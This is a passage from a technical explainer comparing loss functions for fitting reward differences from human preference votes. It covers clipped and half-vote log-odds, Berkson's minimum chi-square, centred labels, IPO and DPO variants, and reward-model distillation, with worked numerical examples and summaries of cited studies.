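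One way to keep the logit finite is clipping, which replaces a label of 0 with a small constant and a label of 1 with one minus that constant. Another is to add half a vote to each side before computing the log-odds, so a 5–0 vote becomes 5.5 to 0.5. The table gives the fitted probability σ(Δ) in the limit of infinitely many panels of five voters.

| Treatment of the votes | True probability 0.6 | True probability 0.8 | True probability 0.95 |
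|---|---|---|---|
| Discard unanimous panels | 0.581 | 0.716 | 0.783 |
| Clip at 0.1 | 0.610 | 0.793 | 0.880 |
| Clip at 0.01 | 0.648 | 0.893 | 0.979 |
| Clip at 0.001 | 0.683 | 0.947 | 0.996 |
| Add half a vote to each side | 0.599 | 0.782 | 0.890 |
| Cross-entropy on the original shares | 0.600 | 0.800 | 0.950 |

With a true probability of 0.8, divided panels contribute 0.621 to the average log-odds. Panels unanimous for the first response outnumber those unanimous for the second by 32.7 percentage points, so they add 0.327 times the log-odds of the clipped label. Clipping at 0.01 gives Δ = 0.621 + 0.327 × 4.595 = 2.125, or a probability of 0.893. Each tenfold cut in the clipping constant raises Δ by about 0.75, and Δ has no upper limit as the constant shrinks. A constant of one in a million, which a programmer might choose to avoid an error message, gives a probability of 0.994.

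Clipping at 0.1 works well in the middle column, but it caps every target at 2.197, which is too low when the true log-odds are 2.944.

The half vote has a better justification. Suppose k of n people prefer the first response and we add a votes to each side. For large n, the average of log((k + a)/(n − k + a)) is approximately

logit(η) + (a − 1/2)(1 − 2η)/(nη(1 − η)).

Setting a = 1/2 removes the error term, leaving errors that shrink roughly as 1/n². But with five voters and η = 0.95, a panel has only 0.25 dissenting votes on average, so the approximation is poor. The half vote corrects a distortion that cross-entropy doesn't have, so adding it to cross-entropy would only shrink Δ, as *VPO*'s adjustment does.

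These errors can make the targets inconsistent with any set of scores, even when the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly. Suppose response A scores 1.386 above B, and B scores 1.386 above C. A then beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time, and A beats C 94.1% of the time. With panels of five and the half-vote repair, the average targets are 1.280 for A–B, 1.280 for B–C and 2.033 for A–C. For any set of scores to match all three, the A–C target would have to be the sum of the other two, 2.560. With equal weight on the three pairs, squared loss puts neighbouring responses 1.104 apart, while cross-entropy recovers the correct gap of 1.386.

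### Berkson's weights

The fits above treat every panel's log-odds as equally reliable, although a share from 100 voters is much more precise than one from five. The variance of a vote share y is η(1 − η)/n. Near η, a small change in y changes logit(y) by 1/(η(1 − η)) times as much. Multiplying the variance by the square of that slope gives

Var(logit(y)) ≈ 1/(nη(1 − η)).

At η = 0.8, this is 0.0625 for 100 voters and 1.25 for five. Statisticians call log-odds computed from observed counts empirical logits. The usual way to combine measurements of unequal precision is to weight each one by the inverse of its variance. Since η is unknown, the observed share replaces it, and the loss becomes the sum over panels of

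n y(1 − y)(Δ − logit(y))².

Minimising this sum is called minimum logit chi-square estimation, a method associated with the statistician Joseph Berkson. If Δ is a weighted sum of known features, as in ordinary logistic regression, a single least-squares calculation gives the solution. Maximum likelihood, which for votes means minimising cross-entropy, requires an iterative calculation.

The weights make estimates from small panels worse. A unanimous panel has y(1 − y) = 0, so it drops out of the fit. With five voters and a true probability of 0.8, the fitted probability is 0.693, compared with 0.716 when unanimous panels are discarded and the rest get equal weight. Adding half votes helps only a little. The blog post *flattened logistic regression vs* (2016) gives the standard formula for the estimated variance, 1/(k + 1/2) + 1/(n − k + 1/2). Under this formula, a 5–0 panel gets less than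 a third of the weight of a 3–2 panel, and the fitted probability is 0.719, compared with 0.782 with half votes and equal weights. The weight depends on the same votes as the target, so a panel that happens to be lopsided counts for less, and the average moves towards 1/2.

Donnelly and Verkuilen (2017), in *Empirical logit analysis is not logistic regression*, studied this problem in psycholinguistics, where researchers often average a participant's answers over a few trials. In their simulations, empirical logits generally gave biased estimates when proportions were close to 0 or 1, especially with very few observations behind each proportion. The bias could also create spurious interactions, making the effect of one variable seem to depend on another. The same bias affects the A, B and C example, where raising a response's score by 1.386 adds 1.280 to the average target when the responses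 start level, but only 0.754 when it is already 1.386 ahead.

The problem doesn't appear in every dataset. *flattened logistic regression vs* compares weighted empirical logits, ordinary logistic regression and logistic regression with 0.1 added to each count, on data from a word-learning experiment with six trials per proportion. All three gave a very similar pattern of results.

### The dispute over minimum chi-square

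Berkson nevertheless argued for decades that minimum chi-square was the better method. He was writing about bioassay, in which an experimenter gives groups of animals different doses and records how many respond. In *Maximum Likelihood and Minimum X2 Estimates of the Logistic Function*, Berkson (1955) accepted that the two methods were equally good in very large samples and used repeated sampling to compare them in small ones. Minimum chi-square always had lower variance and usually had somewhat larger bias, but Berkson considered the bias of both methods small enough to ignore.

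Later work largely supported the numerical finding. Al-Sarraf and Young, in *Properties of Estimators of Parameters in Logistic Regression Models*, note that Berkson's comparison used three groups of ten. They ran a larger simulation with groups of 25, 50 and 100, and compared the methods by mean squared error (variance plus squared bias). In groups of 25, maximum likelihood's error for the slope was 7% to 30% larger than that of weighted least squares on corrected logits. In groups of 100, its error for the intercept ranged from 3% smaller to 7% larger. Maximum likelihood tended to make the slope too steep, while the other methods nearly always made it too shallow. Weighted least squares on corrected logits had the lowest variance and the most bias.

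Two papers in the same 1980 issue of the *Annals of Statistics* continued the argument. Berkson (1980), in *Minimum Chi-Square, not Maximum Likelihood!*, argued that statisticians should judge estimates by measures such as mean squared error and test claimed advantages by simulation. He also objected that maximum likelihood can return an infinite estimate for samples that contain different information. Amemiya (1980), in *The n⁻²-Order Mean Squared Errors of the Maximum Likelihood*, derived a more accurate approximation to the errors and found minimum chi-square better for many parameter values. However, maximum likelihood was better once both estimates were corrected for their leading bias, and the difference was often negligible in practice.

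Davis (1984), in *Comments on a Paper by T. Amemiya on Estimation*, constructed cases in which maximum likelihood had a smaller error than minimum chi-square, even without the bias correction. In the same year, *A Monte Carlo Comparison of Maximum Likelihood and Minimum Chi Square* found some evidence in favour of maximum likelihood for statistical inference. Hughes and Savin (1994), in *Is the minimum chi-square estimator the winner in logit regression?*, calculated the errors exactly for Berkson's examples. Bias-corrected maximum likelihood had slightly smaller errors than minimum chi-square, provided the calculation used Berkson's "2n rule", which replaces a share of 0 with 1/(2n) and a share of 1 with 1 − 1/(2n). For five voters, this is the same as clipping at 0.1.

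### Pairs with one to five raters

A bioassay has a few groups of perhaps ten or more animals, while a preference dataset may have tens of thousands of pairs with one to five judgements each. Adding pairs reduces the variance of a shared estimate, but it doesn't remove a bias present in every panel. Davis (1985), in *Consistency and Asymptotic Normality of the Minimum Logit Chi-Squared Estimator*, gave conditions under which the estimate approaches the true value as the number of groups grows without limit. When panels have a fixed small size, the estimate generally doesn't approach the true value. The table shows the fitted probability for unlimited pairs when the true probability is 0.8 and every panel has equal weight.

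| Raters per pair | Clip at 0.01 | Add half a vote to each side | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.940 | 0.659 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 0.940 | 0.724 | 0.800 |
| 3 | 0.925 | 0.755 | 0.800 |
| 5 | 0.893 | 0.782 | 0.800 |
| 10 | 0.846 | 0.798 | 0.800 |

With one rater, the target can take only two values, and both come from the repair.

The lower variance that Berkson observed reduces the overall error only when there are few pairs. Suppose a model must give the same Δ to G pairs, each with five votes and η = 0.8. Under cross-entropy, the variance of Δ is about 1.25/G and the bias is negligible once G is large. With half votes and equal weights, the variance is only 0.78/G, but Δ is too low by 0.107 on average for any G. For ten pairs, the mean squared errors are about 0.125 for cross-entropy and 0.089 for the half-vote method. For 1,000 pairs they are 0.00125 and 0.012, so the half-vote error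 is nearly ten times as large. The two errors are equal at about 40 pairs.

It is hard to determine how many pairs effectively share an estimate in a neural network, because the network learns which responses to treat alike. But reward modelling depends on pooling evidence across many pairs, so cross-entropy is the safer choice for small panels. The two losses give nearly the same answer if each pair has hundreds of votes and few vote shares are close to 0 or 1.

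### Noise in the log-odds

The squared logit loss is the right choice when labels vary because of errors added to the log-odds. If logit(y) equals the true reward difference plus an error that averages zero, the mean of the logits is the true difference. If the errors are also normally distributed with the same variance for every pair, the squared logit loss is the maximum-likelihood loss. Cross-entropy would underestimate the size of the reward difference, because it fits the average of the probabilities, which the errors pull towards 1/2.

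Suppose a judge model favors whichever response it reads first. Its log-odds for A over B would be 2 without this bias, which adds 1.5 to the log-odds of the first response. The judge then gives A a probability of σ(3.5) = 0.971 when A comes first and σ(0.5) = 0.622 when A comes second. Averaging the log-odds cancels the bias and gives Δ = 2, while averaging the probabilities gives 0.797, or Δ = 1.365. Nait El Barj and Sautory averaged a judge's answers over both orders, but those answers were choices and draws, which have no useful log-odds. Even if a judge outputs probabilities, the bias would need to be checked to see whether it is roughly constant in log-odds.

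Khorasani and colleagues converted each grade k to a label with y = σ(γk). With this formula, the target logit(y) is γk, so the squared logit loss fits Δ to γ times the average grade. Suppose one pair always receives a grade of 1, while another receives 3 and −1 equally often. The squared logit loss gives both pairs Δ = γ. With γ = 2.2, cross-entropy gives 2.2 for the first pair and 0.197 for the second. The squared loss is preferable if the grades are noisy readings on an evenly spaced scale. If the 3 and −1 come from people with opposite preferences, averaging the grades hides the disagreement.

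### Labels computed from scores

If every label for a pair is the same and lies strictly between 0 and 1, both losses have the same minimiser because there is nothing to average. This happens when a label comes from another model's fixed scores. *C-3DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses such cases to classify methods related to DPO by their labels and losses. Its squared loss compares the log-odds of the model's probabilities with the log-odds of the label, so it is the squared logit loss. The table adapts its classification for pairs and adds the minimising Δ for a single label. The paper also includes a version of DPO for ranked lists.

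| Method | Label for the preferred response | Loss | Minimising Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | Cross-entropy | no finite value |
| Conservative DPO | 1 − ε | Cross-entropy | logit(1 − ε) |
| IPO | σ(1/2) = 0.622 | Squared logit | 1/2 |
| RPO | σ(score difference) | Cross-entropy | score difference |
| Distilled DPO | σ(score difference) | Squared logit | score difference |

IPO's designers wanted to stop DPO from increasing Δ without limit, which weakens the restraint the reference model is supposed to provide. Asadi and colleagues argue that IPO achieves this because its label is less than 1, not because its loss is squared. Conservative DPO, which uses cross-entropy, also has a finite minimiser for a single label.

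Distilled DPO comes from *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024). It first trains a reward model on human preferences, then trains the language model so that its own reward difference, Δ, matches the reward model's. The loss is (Δ − (r₁ − r₂))², where r₁ and r₂ are the reward model's scores for the two responses. No clipping is necessary, because these scores are always finite. Training the reward model first also helps, because cross-entropy pools many noisy choices before the model's log-odds are used as a target.

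Fisch and colleagues prove that minimising this loss also finds the policy with the best trade-off between reward and distance from the reference model. If the loss is zero for all pairs, the policy's reward differs from the target reward by a term that depends only on the prompt, as it does for the best policy. The proof requires the reference model to give every possible response some probability and the training pairs to cover all prompts and responses. It also requires the target reward to be finite and deterministic. Vote shares from small panels can have infinite log-odds and vary from panel to panel, so they meet neither requirement.

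Fisch and colleagues tested whether distillation helps when the preference data are misleading. They trained a reward model on human comparisons of Reddit summaries, treated it as the ground truth, and used it to relabel the data. The longer summary won in 61% of the relabeled pairs. They then drew training sets of 30,000 pairs, varying the share won by the longer summary from 20% to 80%, and trained PaLM 2-XS on each. Distillation produced summaries that the reward model scored higher than those from DPO or IPO when longer summaries won in half the pairs or fewer, and also when they won in more than 60%.

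An ensemble did better still on the sets that favoured short summaries. Fisch and colleagues trained five reward models on subsets with different length biases, let the policy match whichever was closest on each batch, and added a penalty for moving away from the reference model. In the harder settings, the closest reward model often had the opposite length bias to the training data. The advantage nearly disappeared on Anthropic's helpfulness data, where they had introduced no bias. The ensemble beat DPO in 49.7% of comparisons and lost 46.9%, while distillation from a single reward model won 48.2% and lost 48.2%.

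These results support training a separate reward model, but they don't isolate the effect of the squared loss. DPO used binary labels and the distilled policies used scores, so the methods differed in both labels and loss.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made a more direct comparison in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, training policies on the same score differences with either a squared loss or a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which has the same gradient as cross-entropy. They treated a 340-billion-parameter NVIDIA reward model as the true judge, using it both to supply the target scores and to evaluate the results. The policies started from Llama 3 models with 8 billion or 70 billion parameters, already trained to follow instructions. The table shows how often the judge preferred the trained model's response to the starting model's on held-out prompts.

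| Training responses | 8B, cross-entropy | 8B, squared | 70B, cross-entropy | 70B, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two per prompt, collected in advance | 69.1% | 63.3% | 78.7% | 72.1% |
| Four per prompt, collected in advance | 70.2% | 60.1% | 77.1% | 76.1% |
| Four per prompt, generated during training | 78.6% | 77.9% | 85.7% | 78.5% |

With four responses, the losses work on the same principle but compare all the scores together. Cross-entropy also did better in all six comparisons on prompts from another source. The 8B figures average three runs, while each 70B figure comes from one run. Ordinary DPO, trained on pairs collected in advance, reached 70.5% and 81.7% on the first set of prompts, although it used only the direction of each preference. Exact score differences therefore gave no clear advantage, even when they came from the judge that would evaluate the policy.

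Noise in the labels can't explain the gap between the two losses, because both had the same fixed targets. They do penalise errors differently when the policy can't match every target. For small errors, the divergence is approximately

½ σ(t)(1 − σ(t))(Δ − t)²,

where t is the target difference. An error of 1 always adds 1 to the squared loss. Under the divergence, it costs 0.120 if the target is 0 and Δ is 1, but only 0.0018 if the target is 6 and Δ is 5. The squared loss therefore puts much more effort into matching the exact size of large score differences, where the better response is already clear. This may have hurt the policies trained with it, but Sun and colleagues didn't test that explanation, and the losses may also differ in how easily training reaches the minimum. When responses were generated during training, one run with the squared loss broke down partway through, while all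 the cross-entropy runs remained stable.

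## Centring labels on a symmetric scale

A squared loss can also use the label itself, rather than its log-odds, as the target for Δ. The targets for labels of 0 and 1 are then finite. But Δ is a difference between two scores, so it should be zero for a tie and change sign when the two items are swapped. A label on a scale from 0 to 1 is 0.5 for a tie and never changes sign. Centring the label on zero fixes this, although the fitted Δ is then no longer a log-odds.

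### Why the target must change sign

If response A scores 2 above response B, then B scores 2 below A. Swapping the responses flips the sign of Δ, so a target for Δ must also change sign, or no pair of scores can match it in both orders. The centred label c changes sign, but the uncentred label stays positive, so using it as a target would require A to score above B in one order and below B in the other.

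A table is skew-symmetric if its entries change sign when row and column are swapped. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008), which ranks items by least squares, stores each voter's comparisons in such a table. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) imposes the same condition on its measure of how strongly one item beats another.

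Ties show what goes wrong without it. Suppose A, B and C are equally good, and raters declare a tie on every pair. The dataset codes a tie as 0.5 and lists the pairs as A–B, A–C and B–C. If the letters stand for scores, the squared loss is

(A − B − 0.5)² + (A − C − 0.5)² + (B − C − 0.5)².

With the scores set to sum to zero, the minimum is at A = 1/3, B = 0 and C = −1/3. A scores highest only because it always comes first in its pairs. On a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 means a tie, the same judgements give scores of 8/3, 0 and −8/3. With centred labels every target is 0, so the three scores are equal.

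The mistake does not show in the output. *Likelihood-Free Significant Rankability Test through Hodge Projection* (2026) points out that a fitted ranking exists whenever chains of comparisons connect all the items, even if the comparisons reflect no common order.

Listing every pair in both orders would also fix the example, because (Δ − 0.5)² + (−Δ − 0.5)² is smallest at Δ = 0. Choosing one random order per pair is less reliable. Of the eight ways to order the responses within the three pairs, six give the rewards 1/3, 0 and −1/3 in some arrangement, and the two circular ones make all three rewards zero. These errors tend to average out in a large dataset, unless the order is related to something the network can detect. If one language model's responses always come first, the network can fit the extra 0.5 by rewarding that model's style.

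Another possible repair is to add a constant b to the prediction and minimise (Δ + b − y)². Fixing b at 1/2 is the same as centring the label at 1/2. Learning b from the data is risky because many datasets put the chosen response first, which makes every label 1. The reward model can then fit the labels perfectly with b = 1 and Δ = 0 for every pair, without learning to tell better responses from worse ones.

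Cross-entropy needs no centring, because swapping the two items turns y into 1 − y and σ(Δ) into 1 − σ(Δ), which leaves the loss unchanged. *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (2025) proves a related result for a family of models that includes Bradley-Terry. If the data contain both orders of each pair, averaging the two probabilities before fitting gives the same scores as fitting them separately. For example, if people choose A 90% of the time when it comes first and 60% when it comes second, the scores are the same as for a probability of 75%. The squared loss on centred labels also averages the two orders. Its targets for A over B are 0.8 and 0.2, which average to 0.5, the centred value of 75%.

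### The share for minus the share against

As under the squared logit loss, Δ approaches the mean of its targets. Since c = 2y − 1 and the mean of y is η, the population minimiser is

Δ = 2η − 1.

For binary labels, Δ equals η − (1 − η), the share of people who prefer the first response minus the share who prefer the second. If 80% prefer the first, Δ is 0.6.

As with cross-entropy, Δ depends only on the mean label. Seven labels of 1 and three of 0 give Δ = 0.4, and so do ten labels of 0.7. Three labels of 0.7 and one of 0.05 give Δ = 0.075, which has the same sign as under cross-entropy, whereas the squared logit loss gave a negative Δ for these labels.

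*Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes a ranking method of this kind for language models. The target for each pair of models is wins minus losses, divided by the total number of comparisons including ties. Six wins, two losses and two ties give a target of 0.4. The method fits scores to these targets by least squares and can weight each pair by its number of comparisons.

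The table compares the two population minimisers. The last column shows the result of wrongly treating the centred Δ as a log-odds.

| η | Δ from centred labels, 2η − 1 | Δ from cross-entropy, logit(η) | σ(2η − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.405 | 0.550 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.386 | 0.646 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 4.595 | 0.727 |
| 1 | 1 | no finite value | 0.731 |

Near a tie, the centred Δ is about half the log-odds. Doubling Δ gives 0.4 at η = 0.6, where the log-odds are 0.405. The gap is larger at η = 0.8, where 2Δ is 1.2 and the log-odds are 1.386, and at η = 0.99 they are 1.96 and 4.595. No change of units can make the two scales agree, because Δ never exceeds 1 while the log-odds grow without bound.

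To convert a centred Δ back into a probability correctly, use (1 + Δ)/2, so 0.6 means 80%. Code written for Bradley-Terry models would apply the sigmoid instead and report 65%. Even for unanimous preferences it would report only 73%, so the model would look badly underconfident although its scores fit the labels exactly. Using the sigmoid would also raise the measured cross-entropy, which at η = 0.8 would be 0.557 instead of the best possible 0.500.

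Both minimisers come from a general recipe in *HodgeRank with Information Maximization for Crowdsourced Pairwise Ranking Aggregation* (2017). The recipe is to choose a symmetric curve that turns score differences into probabilities, apply its inverse to each observed vote share, and fit the results by least squares. The sigmoid gives log-odds, and a straight line gives centred labels. The curve (1 + sin Δ)/2, which the paper attributes to the statistician Frederick Mosteller, gives a target of arcsin(2y − 1). This target stays finite for unanimous panels, at ±1.571. In large panels its variance is about 1/n whatever the true probability, so it avoids the unequal precision that Berkson's weights address.

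Any curved transformation distorts the average when panels are small. With five voters and a true probability of 0.8, the arcsine targets average 0.805, which corresponds to a probability of 0.860, instead of 0.644. Only a straight-line transformation guarantees that averaging the targets gives the same answer as averaging the labels first and then transforming them.

### What shifting and rescaling change

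Multiplying every centred label by a constant multiplies every fitted Δ by the same constant. The ranking stays the same, but the size of the rewards matters in reinforcement learning, where a penalty proportional to β keeps the language model close to its reference. Doubling the rewards has the same effect on the best policy as halving β. Replacing cross-entropy with a squared loss on centred labels while keeping the old β therefore also changes the strength of the penalty relative to the rewards, by a different factor for each pair.

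Adding a constant to every label moves Δ towards whichever response comes first, as in the example with three ties, so it isn't a change of units.

Under this loss, random labelling errors scale every Δ by the same factor. If a fraction ε of binary labels flip, the mean centred label is multiplied by 1 − 2ε. With 10% of labels flipped, Δ falls from 0.6 to 0.48 at η = 0.8 and from 0.98 to 0.784 at η = 0.99, a 20% reduction in both cases. Under cross-entropy, the same errors reduce Δ by 25% at η = 0.8 and by 54% at η = 0.99.

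The sign-flip constraint extends this result to errors that favour one position. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) codes a preference for the first response as 1 and for the second as −1. It proves that flipping the two labels at different rates has the same effect on the loss as flipping both at the average rate. For example, if the order is random and half the wins for the second-listed response are flipped but none of the others are, the average error rate is 25%, so every centred Δ is half its correct value. The result does not cover a rater's fondness for one model's style, which stays with the response when the order changes and becomes part of the fitted reward.

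Two scales can both be symmetric around 0 and still space their grades differently. HelpSteer3-Preference codes its six grades as the whole numbers from −3 to 3, leaving out 0, so the label for "much better" is three times as large as the label for "slightly better". Numbering the same grades 1 to 6 and subtracting 3.5 gives −2.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, which makes the label for "much better" five times as large. Under either coding, swapping the two responses changes only the label's sign.

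A centred scale also makes it easy to confuse a tie with missing data. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* stores 0 for a pair that a voter didn't compare, but gives that entry a weight of 0 in the fit. Suppose everyone prefers A to B and B to C, and nobody compared A with C. The fitted scores should be 1, 0 and −1. If the missing entry counts as a tie, they shrink to 1/3, 0 and −1/3.

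### How IPO arrives at one half

IPO assigns every recorded preference the same target, 1/2, when Δ includes the factor β. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, derive this target from labels of 0 and 1. They designed the method around a response's average win rate against other responses, but their final loss uses one recorded pair at a time.

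They start from a squared loss on the uncentred label, (Δ − y)², and enter each comparison twice. If A beat B, the pair A–B has a label of 1 and the pair B–A has a label of 0. In the second entry the reward difference is −Δ. The two terms add up to

(Δ − 1)² + (−Δ − 0)² = (Δ − 1)² + Δ² = 2(Δ − 1/2)² + 1/2.

The final 1/2 doesn't depend on Δ, so minimising the sum moves Δ towards 1/2. If B had won, the target would be −1/2. Entering both orders replaces y with y − 1/2, which is half the centred label c. Azar and colleagues add that using both orders reduces the variance of the loss.

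With unlimited binary labels, Δ under IPO approaches η − 1/2. At η = 0.8 this is 0.3, compared with 1.386 for DPO. Dividing by β to recover the log-probability ratios widens the gap when β = 0.1. IPO then multiplies the reference model's odds of producing the first response instead of the second by exp(3), or about 20, while DPO multiplies them by exp(13.86), or about a million.

Azar and colleagues illustrate the effect with two possible responses, A and B, where the reference model gives each a probability of 1/2 and everyone prefers A. DPO drives the probability of A to 1 for any β. IPO preserves the reference model's influence by giving A a probability of σ(1/(2β)), which is 0.993 for β = 0.1, 0.622 for β = 1, and close to 1/2 when β is very large.

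Other papers scale the same loss differently. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024) writes IPO as (βρ − 1)², where ρ is the difference in log-probability ratios and Δ = βρ. Its target for Δ is 1 instead of 1/2, so with β = 0.1 the target for ρ is 10, compared with 5 in Azar and colleagues' version. Copying β from one implementation to another can therefore double the intended change in the policy.

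IPO can be extended to fractional labels by using half the centred label, c/2, as the target for Δ. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* calls this conservative IPO. A label of 0.7 has c = 0.4, so its target is Δ = 0.2. The paper's geometric version keeps the target at 1/2 and multiplies the squared error by c², so the same label has a weight of 0.16 but still moves Δ towards 1/2.

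That geometric loss differs from the one direct substitution would give. Geometric averaging replaces Δ with cΔ, and putting this into IPO gives (cΔ − 1/2)², which has its minimum at Δ = 1/(2c). The minimum would be at Δ = 1.25 for a label of 0.7 and at Δ = 2.5 for a label of 0.6, so weaker preferences would produce larger reward differences. The published form avoids this.

### Clipped binary labels

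When all the labels are binary, every squared loss with a sign-flipping target gives the same answer up to scale. A win for the first response has some target k, and a win for the second must have −k. The average target is ηk − (1 − η)k, so

Δ = k(2η − 1).

With the clipped squared logit loss, the fitted difference is also a rescaled centred label, even though the loss contains a logit. Clipping replaces labels of 0 and 1 with ε and 1 − ε, which gives targets of −logit(1 − ε) and logit(1 − ε), so the population minimiser is (2η − 1) × logit(1 − ε). IPO, which Asadi and colleagues classify as a squared logit loss, is the special case ε = 0.378.

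| Treatment of binary labels | Target for a win | Δ at η = 0.6 | Δ at η = 0.8 | Δ at η = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0.490 |
| Centred labels | 1 | 0.200 | 0.600 | 0.980 |
| Squared logit, clipped at 0.1 | 2.197 | 0.439 | 1.318 | 2.153 |
| Squared logit, clipped at 0.01 | 4.595 | 0.919 | 2.757 | 4.503 |
| Cross-entropy | none | 0.405 | 1.386 | 4.595 |

In the first four rows, the difference at η = 0.99 is 4.9 times the difference at η = 0.6. Under cross-entropy, it is 11.3 times as large. Clipping at 0.1 roughly matches the log-odds for moderate preferences, and clipping at 0.01 does so for strong ones, but no single constant matches both. An exact match would require ε = 0.116 at η = 0.6, 0.090 at η = 0.8 and 0.009 at η = 0.99.

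When labels are binary rather than vote shares, ε therefore only sets the unit of reward, which determines the balance between reward and the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

### The linear choice model

Whether 2η − 1 is a sensible reward difference depends on how people's choices relate to the underlying rewards. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) gives the minimiser for binary labels as 2η − 1 under squared loss and log(η/(1 − η)) under logistic loss, which is cross-entropy in the binary case. Its squared loss is (1 − ωΔ)², where ω is 1 or −1. Since ω² = 1, this equals (Δ − ω)², the squared loss on centred labels.

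Each loss recovers the true reward differences under its own choice model. Cross-entropy does so if the Bradley-Terry model holds. The squared loss does so if

P(first preferred) = 1/2 + (R₁ − R₂)/2,

where R₁ and R₂ are the true rewards. A reward difference of 0.6 then produces a preference of 80%, and centring the labels gives back 0.6.

*Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits* (Ailon, Karnin and Joachims, 2014) uses the same formula for a problem where a system repeatedly shows a user two options and learns from the user's choice. It restricts rewards to between 0 and 1, because a difference greater than 1 would imply a probability above 100%.

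This restriction has strange consequences when preferences are strong. Suppose people prefer A to B 90% of the time, so A's reward is 0.8 above B's. As A's reward is at most 1, B's is at most 0.2. People can then prefer B to any third response C at most 60% of the time, even if C is gibberish. Under the Bradley-Terry model, B could also beat C 90% of the time, and A would then beat C 98.8% of the time. Changing the unit of reward doesn't help the linear model, because the largest possible difference in reward still corresponds to a 100% preference.

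The limit also affects the fitted scores. In the earlier example with A, B and C, the Bradley-Terry model holds and neighbouring responses have scores 1.386 apart, so the winning probabilities are 80% for each neighbouring pair and 94.1% for A–C. The centred targets are 0.6 and 0.882. Scores that fit both neighbouring pairs exactly would put A and C 1.2 apart. With equal weight on the three pairs, least squares gives gaps of 0.494 for each neighbouring pair and 0.988 for A–C. Under the linear model, these gaps correspond to probabilities of 74.7% and 99.4%, so the fit understates the close comparisons and overstates the distant one.

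Nishimori and colleagues note that squared loss can still recover exact rewards if we know how rewards produce choices, because we can compute the choice probability from the minimiser. This works for a single pair but fails in the example with three responses, because the fitted differences no longer equal 2η − 1. Converting the fitted differences of 0.494 and 0.988 to log-odds gives 1.083 and 5.130, while the true differences are 1.386 and 2.773. The conversion needs a model flexible enough to match every pair, and a model that gives each response a single score often isn't.

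Agarwal and colleagues accept that the linear model is less realistic than Bradley-Terry, but still favour squared loss in policy training because of its curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes with Δ. Squared loss has a constant curvature of 2. The curvature of cross-entropy is σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)), which falls from 0.25 at Δ = 0 to 0.0025 at Δ = 6. When curvature is low, Δ can be far from the right value even when the loss is very close to its minimum. Their theorem bounds the distance between the trained policy and an ideal one, and the bound is tighter when curvature is higher. They also report that squared loss produced better summaries in their experiments.

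But the ideal policy in the theorem minimises the chosen loss on every pair, so it differs between the two losses. Being closer to the squared-loss ideal is an advantage only if that policy is also a good one. The theorem also assumes that some policy can match the minimiser for all pairs at once, which is impossible in the A, B and C example. Agarwal and colleagues relax this assumption in an appendix, but their result then includes an error term that remains even when training reaches the lowest possible loss.

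The linear model is a reasonable approximation for closely matched responses. At η = 0.7, twice the centred difference is 0.8, which is close to the log-odds of 0.847. The approximation is much worse for datasets that mix close comparisons with obvious ones. For these datasets, cross-entropy keeps the reward differences consistent if the Bradley-Terry model is approximately right.

### Centred labels in the cross-entropy formula

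Centred labels work with squared loss but not with the usual formula for cross-entropy. Replacing y with c gives

−c log σ(Δ) − (1 − c) log σ(−Δ),

whose gradient is σ(Δ) − c. For a tie, c is 0 and the gradient is σ(Δ), which is always positive. Training therefore lowers Δ without limit, as if everyone had preferred the second response. The loss meanwhile falls towards 0, which looks like an excellent fit.

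The formula also gives wrong results for pairs with a clear winner. With unlimited labels, the mean of c is 2η − 1, so the formula is minimised at logit(2η − 1) when η is between 0.5 and 1.

| η | Mean centred label | Δ from the wrong formula | Correct log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.386 | 2.197 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.099 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.386 | 0.405 |
| 0.5 | 0 | falls without limit | 0 |

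The first response gets the lower score if it wins more than half but less than three quarters of the comparisons. If the second response wins more than half, the mean label is negative and the loss has no lower bound.

Converting back with y = (1 + c)/2 before computing cross-entropy avoids the problem. The expression −log σ(cΔ) gives the same loss when labels are exactly 1 or −1, but with fractional labels it becomes the geometric-averaging loss, which ignores ties and doesn't estimate log-odds. It also requires centred labels. If wins and losses are still coded as 1 and 0, each comparison the first response lost contributes a constant −log σ(0) ≈ 0.693 and no gradient, so the model learns only from wins.

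## Reward differences across many responses and in policy training

The minimisers in the previous sections are the best values of Δ for each pair considered separately. A reward model is more constrained because it gives each response a single score.

### Adding differences along a chain

Suppose responses A, B and C have true rewards of 3, 1 and 0, and the Bradley-Terry model holds. The odds that A beats B are e², or 7.39 to 1, and the odds that B beats C are e, or 2.72 to 1. Multiplying these odds gives 20.1 to 1, the odds that A beats C. Log-odds therefore add along a chain of comparisons, as differences between rewards must.

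Average centred labels are not additive across pairs. The averages for A–B and B–C are 0.762 and 0.462, which sum to 1.224, but the average for A–C is only 0.905. No label can exceed 1, so when preferences are strong, the A–C average cannot reach the sum of the other two. The table gives the fitted differences when the three pairs have equal weight.

| Pair | Probability of a win | Mean centred label | Δ from cross-entropy | Δ from squared loss on centred labels |
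|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 0.881 | 0.762 | 2 | 0.655 |
| B–C | 0.731 | 0.462 | 1 | 0.356 |
| A–C | 0.953 | 0.905 | 3 | 1.011 |

Cross-entropy recovers the true differences, while the squared loss again understates the two smaller ones and overstates the largest. The squared-loss difference for A–C is larger than any possible label, so converting it to a probability with (1 + Δ)/2 gives 100.6%.

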